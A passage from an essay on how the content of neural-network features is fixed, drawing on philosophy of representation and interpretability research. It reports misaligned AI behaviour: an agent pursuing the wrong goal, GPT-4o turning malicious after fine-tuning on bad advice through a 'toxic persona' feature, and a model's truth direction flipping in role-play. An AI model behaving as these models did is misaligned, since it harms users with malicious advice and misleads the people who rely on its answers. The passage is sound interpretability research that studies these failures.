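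According to Artiga, the philosophers Goode and Griffiths replied that this argument proves too much. If flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By the same reasoning, the frog's detector represents *something that improves fitness*, and so does every other animal's. For networks, the absurd conclusion would be that every feature represents *whatever reduces the loss*. Goode and Griffiths blamed the comparison of properties at different levels, like *red* and *coloured*. Artiga rejects this diagnosis because anything red must be coloured, but a fly need not improve fitness. He agrees, however, that the argument misapplies Sober's distinction. One difference is that Sober keeps the toy as it is and changes the ball, whereas the argument about frogs replaces the detector with another one. Training would have produced a sand unit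 in other circumstances, but this is a fact about training, and it is doubtful that we can learn much about the grass unit from it.

### Modest and ambitious contents

The two readings of the unit illustrate a more general choice. Buckner distinguishes modest contents, which roughly match what a creature can reliably tell apart, from ambitious ones, which go beyond that but explain its successes. If someone sometimes takes wax fruit for apples, their concept can be read as having the ambitious content *apple* or the modest content *apple-looking*. For the unit, *grass* is the modest content and *cow* is the ambitious one.

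Buckner points out that ambitious contents are hard to refute because they can survive any number of wrong responses. If someone calls a wax apple an apple, we still say they have the concept *apple* and blame them for the mistake. If an electron failed to attract a positive charge, however, physicists would doubt their theory and not say that the electron had made a mistake. He thinks modest contents suit simple components and inflexible animals, and ambitious ones suit creatures that can detect and correct their own errors. A unit in a frozen classifier is a simple component, so on this view its content would be modest.

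The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski that resembles the coin experiment. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the state represents whatever it had to correspond to for the resulting behaviour to be useful, which here is the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this implausible, because the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

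The philosopher Karen Neander avoids this result by holding that a state represents red if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to red. The absence of snorf never caused the state, so selection cannot have favoured the kimu for responding to that absence. Likewise, the unit does not represent cows, because grass activates it whether or not a cow is there.

Neander's theory must also explain why the unit's content is *grass* and not *green pixels*, since the pixels cause the unit's activity more directly than the grass does. Her rule is to prefer the more distant cause if the system was selected for responding to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the distant one. The unit responds to grass by responding to pixels, not the other way round. Cows remain excluded because the rule applies only to causes of the unit's activity.

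Carolyn Price defends Millikan's side. She argues that a wish to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a wish to see red, so it explains the behaviour better. This may be a good defence if we ascribe contents to make sense of behaviour, but it is a poor one if we want to predict what the kimu will do when they see the flag.

### Intervening on the input and on the network

Whichever content we assign to a feature, we need to know which property activates it. If two properties always occur together, we can't find out by observing more inputs of the same kind. Researchers can separate the properties by changing one and leaving the other alone, for example by moving a coin or pasting a cow onto a beach.

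Langosco and colleagues tested both halves of their agent: the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the actor's training. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran on through it all 114 times. So the critic was responding to the wall while the actor kept to a direction, although they had learned together from the same rewards. If the rewards alone fixed the content, both would have to represent the coin, and a description of their content would leave out this difference.

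Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss interchange interventions, which test a hypothesis about the steps by which a network reaches its answer. A researcher runs the network on one input, records the values in the part that supposedly holds an intermediate result, and puts them into a run on another input. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change just as it would if only that result had changed.

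In one example, a network sees two pairs of pictures and has to answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. The hypothesis is that it checks each pair and then compares the results. If the second pair matches in one run but not in another, moving the supposed result for that pair from one run to the other should then reverse the answer. Researchers found that a trained network did work like this, though the intermediate results lay in directions that combined several units, not in single units.

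In the classifier, copying the unit's activity from an image of a cow on a pasture into the run on an image of an empty beach should raise the score for "cow", as amplifying the activity does. But activity recorded from an image of an empty lawn would raise the score just as much, so this intervention does not show which property the unit responds to.

### How causal abstraction defines misrepresentation

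A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the model and corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues use this relation to explain what it would mean for a network to misrepresent something. Suppose the model of the matching task fits a network almost perfectly. The exception is one pair of different pictures, for which the network enters the state it normally enters for identical ones and gives the wrong answer. Judged by the model, the state misrepresents the two pictures as the same.

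However, Geiger and colleagues point out that another model fits the network perfectly. It is the same as the original except that it treats that one pair as an exception, so under this model the response was not an error. This is the disjunction problem again, with models in place of contents. To call the response an error, we have to prefer the model that fits less well. They mention two possible reasons to prefer it. The larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler model might better predict what the network will do elsewhere.

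A frozen classifier does not correct its responses, so simplicity is the only test of error left. In the matching task, the model without the exception is simpler, so the odd response counts as an error. The unit's responses do not count as errors, because "active for cows" is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 training photographs and 700 of the 1,000 later ones, whereas "active for grass" is just as simple and never wrong. If the cases a description gets wrong are scattered, it is reasonable to call them the feature's errors, but if another simple description covers all of them, it is more reasonable to conclude that the first description was wrong. The "coffee" feature that is active on "coffin" is like the unit, because "coff" explains its activity on both words.

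This standard depends on which inputs the researcher looks at and how freely they may divide up the network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which states that if a researcher may divide a network's activity into parts in any way, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. Researchers therefore usually allow only simple divisions, such as directions. Even then, a part located with one set of inputs may play its role only for those inputs. However, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating such parts helps predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar variants of a task, for instance when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers switches to another currency.

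In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about networks outside their training distribution. They argue that a network fitted to data is only an approximation, and that its accuracy on the training distribution does not carry over to other inputs. On data from a known mathematical rule, a model that had recovered the rule could determine that the training data settled 56.3% of the questions about distant inputs. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions. Rocha and colleagues also argue that what the data leave open depends on which hypotheses one considers. The same is true for the unit, since the ten training photographs of grass without cows separate *cow* from *grass*, but no training photograph separates *grass* from *grass or artificial turf*.

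### Do the tests show what training fixed?

All of these tests work on the finished network. A network that got the same weights by chance would give the same results, so the tests measure what a feature currently responds to and does.

Tests on a trained network are still good evidence about its past if it is an ordinary network, because its weights have not changed since training ended. If the unit responds to grass and not to cows today, it did so at the end of training. For a theory like Neander's, on which the response matters, that is nearly all we need to know. These tests do not show how the unit responded earlier in training, but researchers can run them on copies of the network saved at that time.

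On a theory like Millikan's, where a feature's content depends on benefit, tests on the network are not enough to settle that content. A second version of CoinRun could look the same but give the reward for reaching the end of the level instead of for touching the coin. As long as the coin is always at the end and both versions give the reward at the same moment, the pictures and rewards are identical. Two agents, one trained on each version with the same starting weights and random choices, would therefore end up with the same weights. Yet on a benefit theory, the feature that makes the character run right is about the coin in one agent and the end of the level in the other. No experiment on the agents could show this difference, as with the fine-tuned network and its double that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined.

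This pair would be easy to make, unlike a network that arises by chance. One can accept that the two features differ in content, just as two identical keys can belong to different locks. But the difference does not affect how either agent will behave when the coin moves, and that behavior was the reason for asking what the feature represents.

### Verdicts on the unit and the coin agent

The table gives the content and the verdict under each account. In the first case, the unit is active for a dog on a lawn. In the second, the feature is still active after the character has passed the coin. Selected function has two rows because its results depend on whether the response or the benefit counts.

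| What fixes the content | Unit active for a dog on a lawn | Feature active after the character has passed the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations in present inputs | *Grass*, so correct | *The level continues to the right*, so correct |
| Strict learning period | *Grass*, so correct; if cows and grass had never separated in training, no single content | *Coin* and *level* fit equally well, so no single content |
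| Selected function, by response | *Grass*, so correct | *The level continues to the right*, so correct |
| Selected function, by benefit | *Cow*, so an error | *The coin is to the right*, so an error |
| Deployment function | An error for a cattle farmer, correct for a landscape gardener | An error for someone who wants coins, if ordinary levels set the standard |

A feature's present correlations predict well as long as the inputs stay the same, which is what someone who monitors the feature needs. But if they fix its content, a researcher who put the coin back at the end of every level would change what the coin agent's feature represents, just as a change of users did for the classifier.

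The strict learning-period account predicts that training examples which separate two properties matter far more than their number suggests. The CoinRun agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels fit this prediction, but the maze agent does not, since it kept using the location after many exceptions. The account is least plausible where the two properties never separated in training. Dretske introduced the learning period so that a state could be wrong afterwards, but in these cases the account gives the state no single content by which to judge it. His test with rust and air would favour *grass* and *level*, but only by relying on what the state responds to, and the account then gives the same results as selected function by response.

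Selected function by response predicts what happens when the properties no longer occur together. The unit should be inactive for a cow on a beach, and the agent should run past the coin. But this account leaves few cases that count as errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark. A frozen network has no such damage, so the errors that remain are cases like artificial turf, and a critic can always count those as correct by changing the content to *grass-looking*.

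The account that fixes content by selected function, defined by benefit, allows many errors and explains why training kept the feature. It also predicts that training on cows in sand would have produced a feature for sand. But it does not predict how the existing feature will respond to a cow on a beach, and it treats the actor and the critic alike although they respond to different things.

The deployment-function account predicts which failures will bother a system's users, but it has implausible consequences when the users are unusual. Langosco and colleagues used their agent to demonstrate that a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal, and the agent served that purpose by running past the coin. The feature helped it do so by carrying the information that the level continued to the right. On this account, their purpose makes the feature correct in the same levels they chose to show the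 agent going wrong.

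## What happens to a feature's content when training continues?

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after the CoinRun agent had finished training, so only the agent's inputs changed. Developers often keep training a network that already works, and this can change its features too.

Suppose a company trains a network to flag messages that contain insults. One feature is active for insults and makes the network flag the message. A year later the company decides to tolerate insults and flag only threats. It relabels its messages and continues training, so the feature's response to insults now counts as a mistake. The table gives invented figures for how often the feature is active.

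| Updates since the labels changed | Insults without a threat | Threats without an insult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 80% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 95% |

The feature's correlations don't show when its content changed from *insult* to *threat*, if it did. As with the cow unit, the correlations depend on the reference class. After 5,000 updates, most of the feature's activations are on threats if threats and insults are equally common, but on insults if insults are ten times as common.

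The question also assumes that one feature changed, rather than that a new feature replaced an old one.

### Is it still the same feature?

One could identify a feature over time by its direction in the layer's activity, by the inputs that activate it, or by its effect on the output. The moderation feature could keep its direction and still make the network flag messages while the inputs that activate it change almost completely. In the Pythia models that Stecher and colleagues followed, many features instead kept changing direction after their inputs had largely settled.

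If a feature must respond to the same inputs to remain the same feature, its content can hardly ever change, because a feature that started responding to threats would count as a new one. Buckner relies on continuity instead. After each small revision, the state whose pattern of activity is closest to the old state's counts as its continuation. But small revisions can add up to a large change. If a direction keeps turning the same way by one degree per checkpoint, neighbouring checkpoints have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After 90 checkpoints, the direction is perpendicular to where it began.

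We can use continuity to identify a feature as training continues if we want to allow it to change its content, as Buckner does. But when a feature splits, continuity doesn't clearly settle which of the resulting features is the original. Buckner accepts that features can split and calls this "representational mitosis".

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

How much fine-tuning changes a model's features depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model from Google, separately on four tasks. After 2,000 examples of one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones. Chopra then passed both sets through the same sparse autoencoder, and the similarity between the resulting feature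 strengths was only 0.557.

Both figures can be right. If the activations of a layer with two units change from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 99/101, or 0.98, but a feature that is active when the second number is positive switches off. Part of the drop that Chopra found may also come from the autoencoder, which Google fitted to the model before this fine-tuning and which may describe the later activations badly.

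A fixed autoencoder keeps the directions the same and shows changes in when they are active. A crosscoder, which is an autoencoder fitted to two models at once, does the opposite. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it reconstructs the activations of a base model and of the chat model that developers made from it:

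ĥ_base(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,chat + b_chat

Feature j has a single strength fⱼ(x) for each input x but a separate direction d in each model, and the b's are constants. If the direction in the base model has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. When the chat direction is the longer one, researchers measure this with the score

1 − (length in base) / (2 × length in chat)

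A score of 0.5 means that the feature matters equally to both models, and a feature counts as "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9. Earlier researchers had suggested that such features were concepts introduced by chat training.

Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 chat-only features in a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were artefacts. To keep the number of active features small, the standard method penalises long directions, which can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero. Suppose a feature activates with strength 1, and its direction has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length, the crosscoder chooses the length n that minimises (a − n)² + 0.8n, where a is the true length. The solution is n = a − 0.4, which gives 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature therefore gets a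 score of 1, which means chat-only, when its true score is 0.8. A concept can also look new because the crosscoder describes it with a different combination of features in the base model.

Minder and colleagues then used a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise length directly. Its chat-only features mostly passed their tests. One was strongly active for "When were you scared?" and much less active for "When are people scared?". When they added all of the crosscoder's features to the base model's activity and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, a measure of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own fell by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens. Over whole answers, however, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference.

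The method can also miss features that are new. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a feature shared by both models reduces the error in both, so fitting a small crosscoder favours it over an equally useful feature found in only one model. Some of the features the method lists as new may also do little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested the three highest-ranked features that distinguished each narrowly fine-tuned model from its original, and usually only the first one caused the new behaviour.

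Even without these biases, a crosscoder would presumably split the moderation feature in two. The feature's direction stays the same, but insults activate it before the later training and threats activate it afterwards. Since a crosscoder allows one pattern of strengths per feature, its results would show one feature for insults that exists only in the earlier network and another for threats that exists only in the later one. A fixed autoencoder would show one feature with new inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose pattern of activity has shifted. So neither method can establish whether a feature's content has changed, because each depends on an assumption about what makes it the same feature.

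### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced behaviour that appeared after further training to a feature the model already had. Other researchers had found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training it on bad advice. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

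Wang and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model's activity on text from its original training, then applied it to the model before and after it was fine-tuned on bad advice. They chose the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most on a set of test questions, amplified each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had been most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

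On their account, the model learned during its original training to write as many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the villainous ones because writing as a villain makes bad advice more probable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this history, tracing similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misbehaviour, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did. So knowing which texts had activated a feature did not tell the researchers which further training would bring it out.

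The toxic persona feature may have kept its content while its role changed. In the original training, it mostly represented a disreputable speaker already present in the text, which helped the model predict that speaker's words. After fine-tuning, it is active when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question, and it helps make the model respond like such a speaker.

Wang and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might change the model too much for a fixed autoencoder. A fixed autoencoder also makes old features easier to find than new ones. Barez and colleagues describe a more careful procedure that continues fitting the autoencoder in stages and changes the model and the text separately. Researchers can then see whether a feature changed because of the new model or only because of the new text.

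### What earlier training leaves behind

Later training does not always remove the traces of earlier training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six sets of material, one after another. The average activations for the six sets then lay along a straight line, in the order the model had learned them.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in reverse order. Both then trained on the same examples of all ten digits in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal states still differed by 0.139 on average, on a scale where 0 means the networks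 treat the same inputs as similar, and they disagreed on about 3% of the test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the internal difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates.

This shows that a shared final stage of training need not produce the same features. It doesn't show that the networks' features had different contents. When Mutlu trained new classifiers to read the digits from each network's activity, with 500 examples per digit, the average difference in accuracy was only 0.09 percentage points.

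Some traces of training show up only when training resumes. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, with different connections but identical internal activity and output. Adding noise to the inputs did not reveal the difference. When both networks began learning a new task, only one stalled for a while before improving. In the simplest networks, training on one task, then another, then the first again restored even the hidden properties of the weights exactly, so no trace of the second task remained. Adding noise to the labels made these hidden properties drift, and they could then reflect past training.

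Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, found little sign that knowing a network's past helps to predict its future once its present state has been measured. Adding a short summary of the training history made predictions of a network's response to new training 21.4% worse, although with only six test histories they could have detected only a large benefit. In a separate set of 1,560 runs, forecasts of the final error after 12 passes through the data were 30.3% better when based on a compact summary of the run so far than when based on the current error alone. After 48 passes the two kinds of forecast were indistinguishable. If this holds more widely, the past affects what a network will do mainly through its present weights, and a theory that ties a feature's content to the past needs some justification other than better predictions.

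### If the first function lasts

Dretske's account of the learning period suggests that the moderation feature still means *insult*, because that is what it indicated when it acquired its role. On this rule the content never changes, so there is no point of change to find. But after 20,000 updates, in a sample of 100 insults and 100 threats, the feature is active for 95 threats and only 5 insults. It is wrong about 190 of the 200 messages if it means *insult*, but only 10 if it means *threat*. The same reasoning would also count a penguin's flippers as wings that fail to fly, even though they work well for swimming.

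The rule is more plausible if later training hides the old response instead of removing it. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) reports that animals which stop receiving a reward for a behaviour suppress it but don't unlearn it, and quickly resume it when the reward returns. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour that 6,000 examples of insecure code had caused. One could test the network that first flagged insults by restoring the old labels and counting the updates before it flags insults again. If it needs far fewer than a new network, something of the first training survived. However, a quick recovery would show that the network kept a tendency to respond to insults, not that the feature meant *insult* while it was responding to threats.

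### If recent selection sets the function

Paul Griffiths in 1993 and Peter Godfrey-Smith in 1994 defended the view that only recent selection counts, but this leaves open how recent the selection must be. If we average over the last 10,000 updates, the moderation feature has a mixed history for 10,000 updates after the labels changed. If we average over the last 100, its history is mixed for only 100 updates.

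Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg avoid choosing a time window. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace the lineage that connects a trait to its ancestors and divide it wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. If training counts as selection, the feature's states after each update form such a lineage, and selection for responding to insults stops with the first relabelled messages.

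Selection for responding to threats starts a little later. When a feature of the usual kind is inactive for a message, that message changes neither the feature's incoming nor its outgoing weights. At first the feature is active for only 10% of threats. If each update uses two threats without insults, the chance that the feature is active for at least one of them is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the first useful activation comes after about five updates on average. From then on, training favours the feature's response to threats, and its function is to indicate them. It will mostly make mistakes for thousands of updates, but a newly selected trait can perform its function badly.

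The feature need not gain one function and lose the other at about the same time. If the company had first flagged both insults and threats, and only later stopped flagging insults, the feature would have had both functions in between. Its proper content during that period would have been *insult or threat*, and this would not be a way of excusing errors. Training might also reduce the feature's influence on the output to nothing before the feature learned to respond to threats, while another feature took over. The first feature would then be like an emu's wings, which no longer serve for flight, and its content would never change.

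This rule gives an odd result for the toxic persona feature. Fine-tuning on wrong car advice favoured the feature because the feature made such advice more probable, so according to recent selection, its function is to produce wrong car advice. But the fine-tuned model also suggested bank robberies, which fits the older description of the feature as a villain speaking much better. After brief fine-tuning, earlier training can be a better guide to what a feature does than the fine-tuning.

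The rule also has a problem when a network's weights are frozen, because selection needs variation and so it stops. The encyclopedia cites a proposal by the philosopher Peter Schwartz that a trait keeps its function in such periods if it is still useful. The feature would then still have the function of indicating threats as long as this helps with the messages people now send, so conditions of use would play a part even in a theory that starts from past selection.

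### If future correction sets the content

Buckner defines a state's content as whatever further error-correcting learning would probably revise the state to indicate better in its environment, "if it is revised at all". When his three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a big kitty, her state could not yet tell tigers from cats. She would learn the difference, so he holds that the state already meant *cat* and that she made a mistake. His definition therefore explains how a learner can be wrong before learning ends, which Dretske's appeal to a learning period does not explain.

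On Buckner's theory, the moderation feature's content is *insult* as long as the insult labels are in force. When the company switches to the threat labels, further training would, on the invented figures, make the feature better at indicating threats, so its content becomes *threat* at once. Its errors in the sample of 200 messages jump from 15 to 185 before any weight has changed. On Neander and Rosenberg's theory, the content changes about five updates later, because selection has to begin first, whereas Buckner's theory requires only that the correction be likely.

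The switch of labels matters only because it changes the environment. Suppose the company had planned the change for a year. One could say that the feature was always most likely to end up tracking threats, and that it meant *threat* even while every example was training it to respond to insults. Buckner's definition avoids this conclusion by referring to the environment in which the state would be revised. But we then have to decide whether that environment includes only the company's present labels or also its plans, which is another choice of reference class.

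Further training may also not turn this feature into a threat detector. Buckner describes two pressures on a network that learns by prediction. One separates inputs that lead to different outcomes, and the other merges inputs that lead to the same outcome, because the network has limited room. Under the new labels, insults lead to the same outcome as friendly messages, so the second pressure favors merging them. The most likely result may be that the insult feature fades while a different feature comes to track threats. The insult feature would then not have the content *threat* under Buckner's definition, and it's unclear what else it would represent.

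Buckner would object to the example because the company supplies the labels. He excludes learning in which an outside teacher supplies the right answer, since the theory would then rely on the teacher for what it is meant to explain. In his own example, a creature mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck and expects quacking and feathers. When they don't appear, it can detect the error without a teacher. Text prediction is closer to this case, since it needs no labels.

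### When no correction will come

Most networks in use have frozen weights, so nothing will revise their features. Buckner concludes that frogs that keep snapping at pellets, however often the pellets turn out not to be flies, lack forward-looking content, though they may have simpler kinds. By the same reasoning, the moderation feature would lose its forward-looking content when the company froze the weights. A copy still in training would keep it, even if both copies had identical weights at that moment.

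The clause "if it is revised at all" may not prevent this, even though one can ask how training would revise the feature if the company resumed it. Buckner defends the clause against a reviewer, but his defence concerns systems that could improve. He refuses to ascribe ambitious contents to agents that are "constitutionally incapable" of improving when they have good evidence of error. A frozen network differs somewhat from the frog, because its developers can restart its training. But that ability belongs to the developers, and Buckner bases content on the agent's own ability to detect its mistakes.

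If we allow the developers' help, the content depends on which training they would resume. Insult labels and threat labels would change the frozen feature in different ways, and the company may not plan to train on either. So on this theory, the frozen feature either has no forward-looking content or has content that someone must choose. We could still give it a simpler kind of content, such as what it was recruited to indicate, but that brings back the dilemma Buckner wanted to escape.

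### Changes within a prompt

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt while it reads. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, which stands for in-context learning of representations, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They then gave the model Llama 3.1 a long sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, without describing the grid. To see whether the model's internal states came to reflect it, they computed

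E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of words, h is a word's average activation, and A is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. E is small when neighbours have similar activations. E fell as the sequence grew, and shortly after E reached its minimum, the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. Plots of the activations showed the words arranged in a grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer and nearly opposite each other in a later one, matching their positions on the ring.

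The old meanings sometimes persisted. When the researchers scrambled the order of the days of the week, the ordinary ring from Monday to Sunday remained the strongest pattern in the activations, and the new order appeared only in weaker patterns. The model still learned to name the new neighbours.

Because no weights changed, these states get no new content under either the first-function rule or the recent-selection rule. They might under Buckner's theory, because they change in a way that improves the model's predictions, though the improvement lasts only as long as the prompt. It is unclear whether this counts as learning from errors. Park and colleagues suggest that the model performs a kind of implicit optimisation. Durstewitz and colleagues doubt the stronger claim that it runs gradient descent internally, and think it may be recalling similar examples.

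The new arrangement may also have little use outside the sequence. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models the same kind of sequence. The models continued it well when it was part of their own answer, but struggled when a user supplied it and asked for the next word, although the grid was just as clear in their activations. In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule such as "two squares down" from examples. They reached only about 40% on a small grid, whereas some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the position of each word. Lepori and colleagues call such states inert. On an information principle, the states represent positions on the grid, but on a use principle, they do so only while the model is continuing the sequence.

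A direction that looked stable can reverse its apparent meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked in the model Gemma 3 for a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. With the first direction they found, false answers moved to the "true" side when a prompt told the model that it was opposite day, so they fitted the direction again on examples that included opposite day. They then had the model read a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. Answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" switched sides, while answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, did not. The effect appeared even when another model had written the conversation, but it was much weaker when the text was openly a science-fiction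 story.

If the direction represents truth, these states are errors. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the direction might always have represented *true according to the current speaker*, which matches the truth when there is no earlier conversation. This description fits both the cases that switched and the ones that didn't, since a character who claims to be conscious can still know that sound needs air. It also doesn't require the content to change, which fits the frozen weights. But if fine-tuning strengthened the direction because the direction helped the model give true answers, a theory based on selection would still support *true* as the content, and the switched answers would be errors.

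Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing the model's activity along the direction had very different effects on its output at different points in a conversation. A researcher who tests the direction only on single questions can therefore be wrong about what it indicates and does after a long exchange.
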